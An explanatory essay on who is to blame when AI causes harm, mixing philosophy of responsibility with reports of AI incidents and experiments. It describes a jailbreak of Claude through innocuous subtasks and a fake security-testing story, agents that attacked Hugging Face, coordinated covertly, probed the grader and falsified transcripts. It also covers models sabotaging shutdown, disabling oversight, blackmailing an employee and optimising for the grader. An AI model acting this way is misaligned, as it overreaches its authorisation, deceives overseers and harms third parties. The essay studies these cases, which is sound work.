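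The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks the problem comes from a new kind of agent. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a summary of his lecture, describes AI as able to solve problems and shape events without any understanding, intention or real reasoning. Giessler (2026), in *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, summarises a 2025 article in which Floridi places such systems in a third category between persons and tools. An AI agent acts autonomously, as a person does, but like a tool it has no moral standing and cannot be responsible.

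On this account, several parties share responsibility for what the agent does, but each party's share is too small to be useful. In the make-money theft, Brown intended the goal but not the harm. The deployer set up the service but did not choose the theft, and the developer built the system without wanting it to behave this way.

This describes well how the people involved might feel, and why each might wait for another to act. It is less convincing as a claim about how much blame they deserve, because it assumes that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it, which Kiener denies. Placing an agent in Floridi's third category also doesn't establish whether the developer was careless, which matters more to the developer's blame than the kind of agent it built.

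### Denials of the gap

Like Porter, the Cambridge handbook chapter denies that losing control of an autonomous system excuses the people who chose to use it. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, has one at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car doesn't know when or where it will crash, but knows, or should know, that it might hit a cyclist.

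The chapter accepts that there may still be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. This gap is small for cars, which can go wrong in only a few familiar ways. It could be much larger for a general-purpose AI, which might do almost anything that a person can do with a computer. A developer can always foresee that such a system might do *something* terrible, but that is too vague to give much guidance about what to prevent. Still, given the warnings about power-seeking, a developer could have foreseen an AI's aim even if not its method.

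Simpson and Müller answer Sparrow by asking how many failures a machine may have before it becomes wrong to use it. Engineers design to a *tolerance level*. A bridge built to withstand all but the rarest storms may eventually fall in one, and if the design was reasonable, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that the tolerance level for military robots need not be zero, because exposing people to some risk can be permissible. A death that is nobody's fault would then be a tragedy, but it would not show that anyone had treated the victim like vermin.

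In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He regards holding others responsible as a flexible practice with several parts, such as judging someone's character, asking for their reasons and imposing a penalty. We already adjust these for children, people with mental illness and institutions, and he thinks we could adjust them for machines. His argument shows that we could respond to the Zonda theft, but not that anyone would deserve a penalty for it. Matthias and Sparrow think there may be no one who does.

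Peter Königs argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that it is unclear when gaps would arise, and that people who believe in them have not explained why they would be bad. The handbook chapter also suggests that a gap might do little harm. People may blame someone to prevent a repeat or to show that the victim mattered. Engineers can often prevent a repeat by repairing the system instead, and people have other ways to show that the victim mattered, such as a funeral.

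Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that people who dismiss the gap underestimate what is new about AI. If the people who design and run a system can regularly avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Angry people with no proper target may also pick a scapegoat. The point about care is a good answer to the idea that it is enough to repair a model after it robs a bank, because a developer that expects no blame has less reason to look for the problem before the robbery.

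Still, the argument shows a gap in fewer cases than it first seems to. Brown is to blame for the ordered theft, and the developer probably knew enough to be culpable for the make-money theft. The power-seeking theft leaves a gap in culpability only if the developer took proper care and had good reason to think the remaining risk was acceptable. In that case the developer would be like the bridge's engineers, except that the AI robbed the bank on purpose. Because the theft was deliberate, people would keep looking for someone to blame, and some philosophers suggest blaming the AI.

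### When a machine could be to blame

We already blame some things that are not human, such as corporations. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that corporations and AI systems are both non-human agents with goals. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and List takes this as a provisional reason to believe that they are agents. By his definition, an agent needs only a representation of how the world is, a representation of how it would like the world to be, and the ability to act on both.

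A chess program might meet this definition, and nobody would blame it for anything. Blame requires more. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible:

- **A moral choice.** The agent faces options that differ in whether they are right or wrong.
- **Understanding.** It can judge those options morally and has access to the evidence it needs to do so.
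- **Control.** Which option it takes is up to the agent.

Matthias relied on an idea of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who explain it as *responsiveness to reasons*. The agent must be able to recognise reasons and to act differently when there is a good enough reason to. An investigator could test the Zonda AI for this by changing the circumstances. The AI responds to some reasons if it would have left the accounts alone on learning that police were watching them, but it may not respond to moral reasons if it would have robbed a children's hospital just as readily. Philosophers disagree about whether to blame psychopaths who seem to have a similar limitation, so the test might not settle whether the AI is to blame.

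List thinks an AI could in principle meet the conditions for responsibility. He suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are capable of moral agency or someone else has accepted liability. The second option is important because moral agency could be hard to verify. An AI can produce excellent moral arguments when asked and ignore them when it acts.

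The comparison with corporations is a useful reply to the claim that only humans could be responsible. But a corporation has human members who can understand that fraud is wrong and object to it, whereas an AI has to supply all of its moral understanding itself. Fines also influence a company largely because its owners and managers dislike losing money. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites, use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that neither robots nor corporations are morally responsible.

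Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University, proposes sharing responsibility between people and machines without requiring machines to have minds. BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* describes his paper in the journal *Topoi*. Noh accepts that AI systems don't form intentions or understand the moral meaning of what they do, and that people often cannot predict them. He therefore draws on theories of agency that aren't modeled on humans, including Floridi's. Programmers, users and AI agents would share a duty to deal with harm the AI causes, even if nobody intended or expected it.

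A duty to deal with harm is different from blame. We could require the Zonda AI to report the theft, return the money and help to close the security hole without thinking that the AI deserved blame, just as we require a smoke alarm to sound. Noh's proposal could therefore work even if List is wrong about moral agency. But it does little to settle who was at fault, and an AI that stole to gain influence might not carry out its share of the duty.

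Bryson's worry about who benefits when people blame machines applies here too. Timaite and Castelle (2025) point out in *Agents Without Agency* that the chance to shift blame may give companies an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents. This incentive is a reason to distrust a company that blames its AI, but it doesn't prove that no AI could be to blame. Even if an AI were to blame, its developer could be to blame as well.

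### Whether a trained system's aims are its own

A superintelligence might understand morality better than any human and have complete control over its actions, but people would still have designed the training that gave it its aims. Someone might conclude that those aims belong to those people, or to nobody, and that the AI is no more to blame than a puppet.

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for humans. Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), describes a man called Plum who kills someone for selfish reasons. Plum thinks about what to do, acts on his own desires and could respond to other reasons. Pereboom tells the story in four ways:

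1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment through a device in his brain.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and then left him alone.
3. His family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

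Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not to blame when neuroscientists control him from moment to moment. He then argues that no difference between successive cases is enough to change that judgment. If he is right, Plum is not to blame in the ordinary case either, and neither is anyone else whose actions result from causes beyond their control.

Alfred Mele gives a shorter version in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess called Diana knows the laws of nature and the exact state of a deterministic world. She creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, arranging its atoms so that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie has a normal life and makes up his own mind. If he is not to blame for that act, it is hard to say why an ordinary person in such a world would be to blame for theirs, since the only difference is that nobody planned the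 ordinary person's zygote.

An AI's training partly resembles both Plum's programming and his upbringing, because developers shape the system before it can object and then let it act. But they have much less foresight than Diana. In the power-seeking theft, they did not plan the robbery or know that the AI wanted influence. If Ernie is excused because somebody else planned his action, that excuse doesn't cover the power-seeking AI, though it would apply much better to an AI whose developers had deliberately trained it to rob banks.

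Pereboom thinks the planning doesn't matter, because Plum would be equally blameless if a machine that formed by chance, with no designer, had manipulated him. In his view, Plum is excused because the causes of his action were beyond his control. This would excuse the power-seeking AI, but if the world is deterministic, it would also excuse Brown for ordering a theft. Anyone who uses the argument to show that machines cannot be to blame, but still blames people, needs another difference between them.

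*Compatibilists*, who think that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine what they do, have two main replies. Some, such as Michael McKenna, start with the ordinary Plum, whom most of us would blame, and argue that a manipulated Plum who met every condition for responsibility would be to blame too. Others look for a difference between the cases. One suggestion is that manipulation bypasses a person's ability to examine and change their values, whereas a normal upbringing helps develop it.

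The second reply is harder to apply to an AI, because training produces its values and its ability to examine them together, so there was no earlier AI whose judgement the developers bypassed. A newborn baby has no earlier judgement to bypass either, but we don't conclude that adults never own their values. A better test might be whether the trained system can question the values training gave it. If an AI considered its desire for influence, understood the objections and kept the desire, we would have more reason to call the desire its own than if the AI could not consider it. This would not be conclusive, since Bostrom expects an AI to keep almost any goal it happens to have.

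*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) gives a compatibilist account that applies directly to machines. A system has free will if it is an agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that its aims make the difference to what it does. In the power-seeking theft, the AI meets the control condition if it would still have robbed the bank in similar circumstances with its aim of gaining influence, but would not have done so without that aim. List does not require the system to have controlled how it got its aims. Judges don't require a thief to have chosen everything that formed his character, because they could then never convict anyone.

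List argues that whether software can have alternatives depends on how closely we describe it. If we specify every electrical state in the hardware, only one action may be possible, because the present state determines what the software does next, but several may be possible if we specify only what the system believes and wants. He thinks the second description is the one that matters for choice, in humans as well as machines.

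If List is right, a superintelligence's aims could be its own in the same sense as a person's, even though people designed its training. This would not excuse the designers. When neuroscientists program Plum at birth and he later kills someone, anyone who blames Plum will presumably blame the neuroscientists too.

### A system with no experiences

Plum and Ernie are conscious, but a superintelligence may not be, in which case nothing would feel good or bad to it.

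The case for a gap would be just as strong, because its premises about control and knowledge concern the people. The premise that the machine cannot be to blame would become easier to defend. Sparrow says a responsible agent must be able to suffer, and the handbook chapter says other people's praise or punishment must be able to affect it, physically or mentally. The chapter doesn't rule out machines meeting this condition one day.

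List's conditions for agency and free will would also apply to an AI with no experiences, since they concern what a system represents, what it aims at and what difference its aims make. He considers consciousness relevant to a separate question, whether we would owe the system stronger moral consideration for its own sake. The manipulation arguments apply in part. If they show that a conscious person is not to blame for aims that others gave him, an AI with no experiences is presumably not to blame for such aims either. But if the compatibilist replies succeed, they answer only the objection that other people shaped the AI's aims, and the AI might still not be responsible because it feels nothing.

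Moral understanding is the hardest part to judge. A system with no experiences might predict exactly which actions people would call wrong, and avoid them. Philosophers disagree about whether it could grasp *why* it is wrong to rob someone if nothing had ever mattered to it. The answer determines whether it can meet List and Pettit's condition of understanding.

Punishing an AI that cannot suffer may still make sense as a deterrent, though it cannot make the AI suffer as much as it deserves. An AI that wanted influence and expected to lose it after a theft would have a reason not to steal, even if the loss would not feel bad. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that robot crimes would leave "no appropriate subject of punishment". That objection is strong against punishment for its own sake but much weaker against penalties that only aim to change behaviour.

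### Nobody able to impose a penalty

Punishment can deter an AI only if the AI expects that someone will be able to impose it. Every penalty on Sparrow's list also depends on someone having the power to impose it. People can lock up or destroy a machine only if they can overpower it, and a court can fine or dissolve a corporation because the state is stronger. A superintelligence that controlled the courts and the police would be in a different position from any corporation or robot these philosophers have in mind.

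Blame would also lose much of its effect without formal punishment. Giessler describes a 2024 paper by Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, who argue that accountability depends on *mutual vulnerability*. People can hurt or shame each other, damage each other's relationships and upset each other's plans, which gives them reasons to answer for what they do. An AI may already be immune to shame. A superintelligence might be immune to all of these harms, while the people trying to hold it to account would remain completely vulnerable to it.

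The superintelligence could still be to blame, just as a tyrant who dies peacefully in power is still to blame for his crimes. But the tyrant's victims could not make him pay compensation or prevent him from doing it again, and a threat to punish him later would not have stopped him if he was sure of winning. Such threats would work worst against the most dangerous AIs, since the better an AI's chances of taking control, the less it has to fear from anyone afterwards.

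If the AI in the power-seeking theft has only some stolen money, the developer could still switch it off, and the bank could try to recover its losses. If a superintelligence had taken over the bank, the courts and the power supply, it might be entirely to blame, but the only people anyone could still punish would be those who built it.

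## Telling whether an instruction or the system's own aims caused a harm

In each of two large operations in 2025 and 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers and stole passwords and private data. People had ordered only one of the operations, and investigators could tell which because they had records of the agents' instructions. Such records don't always show why an agent acted as it did, so researchers also run experiments in which they change an instruction, or a model's beliefs, and see whether the bad behaviour stops.

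### Two intrusions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation against about thirty organisations, including financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. The attackers broke into a few of them, and Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state backed the operation. People chose the targets and built the system that ran the attacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude's training would normally lead it to refuse, so the attackers gave it small tasks that looked innocent and told it it was helping a security company test defences.

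In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and no task authorised them to attack Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) treats the intrusion as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

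AI did most of the hacking in both cases, so the amount of work an AI does is a poor guide to who caused the harm. The espionage campaign was misuse because it would not have happened without the people who chose the targets, even though it was almost autonomous if measured by how rarely people stepped in. The theft that Brown ordered was misuse too, and Brown also left nearly all the work to the AI.

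Claude's part in the campaign is harder to classify. If it accepted the story about testing defences, it lacked the information that would have shown its work was harmful, and Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake. The case would then involve both misuse by the people and a mistake by Claude that resulted from their deception.

### What the agents at OpenAI were told and what they did

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the Hugging Face intrusion. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The transcripts included each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

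The instructions were fairly clear. They told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail the task. Brown's request to make money, by contrast, didn't mention any limits.

But many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. This was unintentional, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

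Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

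| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that would score their work | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents were interested in the scoring program because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version had no such check and they could have passed by submitting those flags.

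Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its chain of thought, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

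### How far each category fits

The Hugging Face intrusion is a poor fit for the category of misuse. OpenAI told its agents to hack and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, but it wanted them to attack only the test programs.

Misspecification fits better, although the fault lay more in the tasks and the training than in the wording. The agents had no acceptable way to finish an impossible task, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it and received a high reward, which is specification gaming. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as one of the training runs behind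 the research model went on.

Some of what the agents did looks more like autonomous harm, because nobody had asked them to do it. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help other agents cheat.

One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that agents may have acted on requests from strangers on the message board because they had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised a substitute and earned rewards. If the researcher is right, the agents learned a habit of cooperation that suited their training and then applied it where nobody wanted it, which is goal misgeneralisation.

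The message board also produced a case that fits none of the three categories well. An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. It was following an instruction from another AI. To classify a case like this, an investigator has to trace the second agent's aim back to a person or to an aim that no person supplied.

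The intrusion was closest to the make-money theft. Most of the agents were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them, and the investigators did not report any that sought influence for its own sake. The intrusion was more worrying in one respect, because OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond clear limits, whereas Brown's AI had no stated limits.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Each of these may have been necessary for the incident to happen. But OpenAI's other findings make it sound less like bad luck. OpenAI's training had strengthened the habits involved, and agents had used an earlier message board in May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to be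 stopped.

### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates their investigation could cover and could remove confidential information from their report. They write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals they note. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

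Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available, because many were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They noticed that it often adopted the agent's point of view, which could make the agent's reasons seem better than they were. They found no case of it lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to deceive the scoring program.

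A more serious limit on determining the cause was that the investigators could not run the main research model, and its training was outside their remit. They could report the reasons that agents wrote down, but they could not remove one of those reasons and see whether the attack still happened.

The reason a model writes down may not be its real one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The hint often changed a model's answer, but the models frequently didn't mention it in their chain of thought. Similarly, an agent that wrote about helping its peers could have had another reason to join the attack.

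### Controls and contrived stories

Experiments can show more than a transcript can because researchers can hold everything else constant while they change a suspected cause. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that many experiments on AI misbehaviour haven't done this. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

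Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers may be prompting models in much the same way. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models could hide their abilities from evaluators, but the result could show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers gave a model a goal, such as improving public transport, and told it to achieve the goal at all costs. When the model then learned that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight system to protect the goal the researchers had given it.

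Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which a model acting as a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and used this to blackmail the employee. They point out that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to achieve its goal. Anthropic acknowledges this in the study's supplementary material. They conclude that the study shows what a model can do but reveals little about how often a model would do it in ordinary use.

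One remedy they suggest is to repeat such experiments with a harmless story. Suppose a model is told both to finish its work and to shut down, and it sometimes carries on working. Researchers could tell another copy to recommend one dessert and also tell it that a different dessert is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the conflict between instructions may explain why it sometimes carries on working, without supposing that it wants to survive.

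The Hugging Face intrusion is a partial counterexample to this criticism, because nobody had designed the test to tempt agents into attacking another company. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which put them under unusual pressure, but that pressure arose by accident, which suggests it could arise again. The warning about instructions still applies, because the agents had a goal from OpenAI and an investigator has to work out how much of their behaviour came from it.

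### The dispute over shutdown

An experiment on shutdown led to a dispute over this question. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models maths problems to solve. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to allow itself to be shut down.

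Some people took this as a sign that models want to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested a simpler explanation, that the models could not tell whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. A model that looked around first and then complied counted as a failure.

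| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown mattered more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini. When Gemini failed to comply, it had usually written that it needed to finish the problems or save its progress. The team concluded that this experiment gives little evidence that the models want to survive. They think the behaviour shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, not a model pursuing its own agenda.

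The wording was a but-for cause of the resistance, since the resistance disappeared when the wording changed from the second version to the third. The model also contributed, because one with no tendency to put its task ahead of a shutdown order would have complied even under the vaguer wording. Like the make-money theft, the resistance required both an unclear instruction and a model ready to act badly on it.

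The last condition separates resisting in order to survive from resisting in order to finish the problems. Only a model that valued survival for its own sake would still have a reason to resist after submitting its answers. Gemini always complied, which supports the second explanation. The team accepts that the model could still have had a mild wish to survive if it cared more about following instructions.

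Palisade has replied that it never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that it also thinks they resisted mainly to finish the task. But it found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it in every model. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording and found it worked less well than their own. Palisade also argues that people can find wording to eliminate almost any behaviour if they search long enough, so finding such wording does not explain the behaviour.

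A critic who commented on the Google DeepMind study raised a different objection, that Bostrom's argument about survival only requires a model to recognize that being switched off would interfere with its goal, not to value its life. Gemini seems to reason this way in its chain of thought. The critic thought that explicit instructions had outweighed this reasoning, and that nobody could write an instruction against every harmful action that might help a model with its task.

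One of the researchers answered that the reasoning has a narrow version and a general one. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its current task. In the general version, training has taught the model to protect itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought the narrow version was enough to explain the results. The critic replied that the general version is only the narrow reasoning applied to more tasks, and that better models will apply it more widely.

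They mostly agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about what to expect from later systems, which the experiment does not test. Gemini had nothing left to protect after it submitted its answers, but an AI with a goal lasting years would nearly always have something left to do.

Test runs also can't rule out rare failures. A model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a test with 10,000 agents, that could mean about 30 failures. Even one could matter, because a single agent started the message board on which the Hugging Face attack developed.

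### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI's agents worked hard to find out how the scoring program worked. They may have been aiming for a high score more than for what OpenAI had asked them to do. During training, an automatic *grader* scores a model's attempts, and the model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what they ask.

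In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

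The models were versions of o3 from early and late in one training run, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did whatever it believed the grader wanted, even though this went against what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. The early version was much less sensitive to the grader.

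The researchers did not simply tell the models what the grader wanted, because a capable model might disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test. They also changed two beliefs at once, so that the models believed the grader and OpenAI's leaders wanted opposite things and could not both be pleased. In earlier trials, they had changed only the models' beliefs about one party's preferences, and the models drew conclusions about everyone else's. For example, a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style of code, decided that the leaders must support the law, and switched to that style.

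To check that the method worked, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. They then applied it to harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured the difference between the two copies as

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

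where p is how often the model chooses a style when it believes the grader prefers it, and q is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it. A gap of zero means that the model favours neither party. This formula works better than subtracting percentages because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to change. Applied to the broken promises, it gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

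Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against leaders, changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to everyone. Another model showed a similar effect when other researchers trained it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

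This is good evidence that training can make a model care about its grader, but the method has side effects. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because both drew attention to honesty. All the tests involved programming, and the o3 results come from versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training. The research model that led the Hugging Face attack was a different model.

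Reward-seeking would explain many of that model's actions, including its interest in a scoring check that did not exist. It is a less obvious explanation for agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help others. Some of them believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One with a large budget left hesitated over the loss before concluding that its own prospects were "already near zero".

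Reward-seeking is also hard to classify as either misspecification or autonomous harm, because people designed the reward but nobody told the model to make reward its goal. Correcting the reward might not stop the reward-seeking, so in that respect it is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to specification gaming.

More seriously, a model might want approval only as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues note that it could please its grader to avoid being modified, then use its freedom later to gain influence. Their method would give the same result for this model as for one that just likes high scores. If the AI in the power-seeking theft had taken their test before it met Brown, it could have seemed to want only to do well. The two kinds of model should behave differently once no grader can affect them, but that is also when a mistake about an AI's aims would be most dangerous.

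### Evidence that would settle the cause

To identify the cause of a harm, an investigator needs more information than companies usually publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides causes into those in the system, such as its training data, those in its surroundings, such as a malicious message, and those in its reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. It points out that existing reporting relies largely on public information, which omits an agent's chain of thought and browsing history because they may be sensitive.

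The most basic evidence is everything the agent read, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any messages from other agents. In the espionage campaign, a single task could have looked like ordinary security work, and the purpose became clear only when Anthropic looked at the tasks together. At OpenAI, someone who read only the original instructions would not have learned that agents were taking orders from each other. With a full record of Brown's conversation, an investigator could immediately tell the ordered theft from the other two.

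Training history can help explain why a model responded to its instructions as it did. An investigator would want to know whether similar behaviour had earned rewards and when it became common. Developers often save versions of a model during training, so they could give each version the same task and find out when it started to misbehave. Højmark and colleagues, for example, compared early and late versions of o3. Outsiders cannot do this without the developer's help.

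The most direct test is to rerun the tasks with altered instructions. In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and supporting software it uses in its products. In some cases, attempts to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which caused the drop. The models may also still have had a tendency to cheat, since good instructions can suppress a tendency without removing it.

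A fuller set of reruns could test the suspected causes separately.

| What to change | What it would suggest if the attack stopped |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that can be solved | The impossible tasks were a cause |
| Tell agents to stop and report a task they cannot solve | They lacked an acceptable way to give up |
| Tell agents that the scoring program checks only the flag | They were trying to get a pass |
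| Remove messages from other agents | The agents influenced each other |
| Use a version of the model from earlier in training | Later training made the model more willing to attack |

If the attack continued after one of these changes, the investigator could not rule out the cause it removed, because another might have taken its place, just as the AI's own aim could have led it to rob the bank without Brown's order. To find such backup causes, the investigator would have to test the changes in combination. Five changes, each either made or not made, give 32 combinations, so testing each combination 1,000 times would take 32,000 runs. This is possible, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the original test, but it would be expensive because some of those agents worked for days.

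Models may also behave differently in a rerun because they recognise it as a test. In the shutdown experiment, when Gemini did not comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of runs without an advance instruction and 89% of runs in which it had been told in advance to allow a shutdown. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes identified a conflict between a grader and a user, treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

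Evidence from inside a model may be harder to fake. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers identified patterns of internal activity related to grading. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This closely resembles an experiment on beliefs, except that the researchers changed the suspected cause directly instead of relying on the model to believe a story.

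A superintelligence would probably be much better than current models at recognising a rerun, and it might alter the records of what it had done. Investigators would then depend on evidence saved before the harm and kept out of the system's reach, including earlier versions of the system. OpenAI moved its copies of the main research model into restricted storage after the intrusion, so someone could still run these tests on it. When Wijk and colleagues asked to use the model, OpenAI told them that even its own researchers could not use it.

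## How people divide cause and blame between user, developer and AI

Even when people agree on what an AI did and why, they may disagree about whom to blame. Psychologists study this by asking people to read short stories that state the cause and then rate everyone involved. In the bank theft story, participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime, whether Brown or the AI. They also judged a person more harshly than an AI for the same act, and blamed a careless developer heavily.

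### Ratings of the three thefts

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies of the Zonda theft with British and American participants recruited online. Each participant read one version of the theft and rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. The ratings were separate, so a participant could give every party 100.

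In the first study, 50 people read about the make-money theft. They rated the AI at 80 for cause and 78 for blame, and Brown at 42 for cause and 45 for blame. Participants mentioned intention or foresight in 26% of their explanations, autonomy in 20% and breaking a rule or norm in 18%.

The second study divided about 160 people among the three thefts.

| | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
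|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered theft | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Make-money theft | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Power-seeking theft | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

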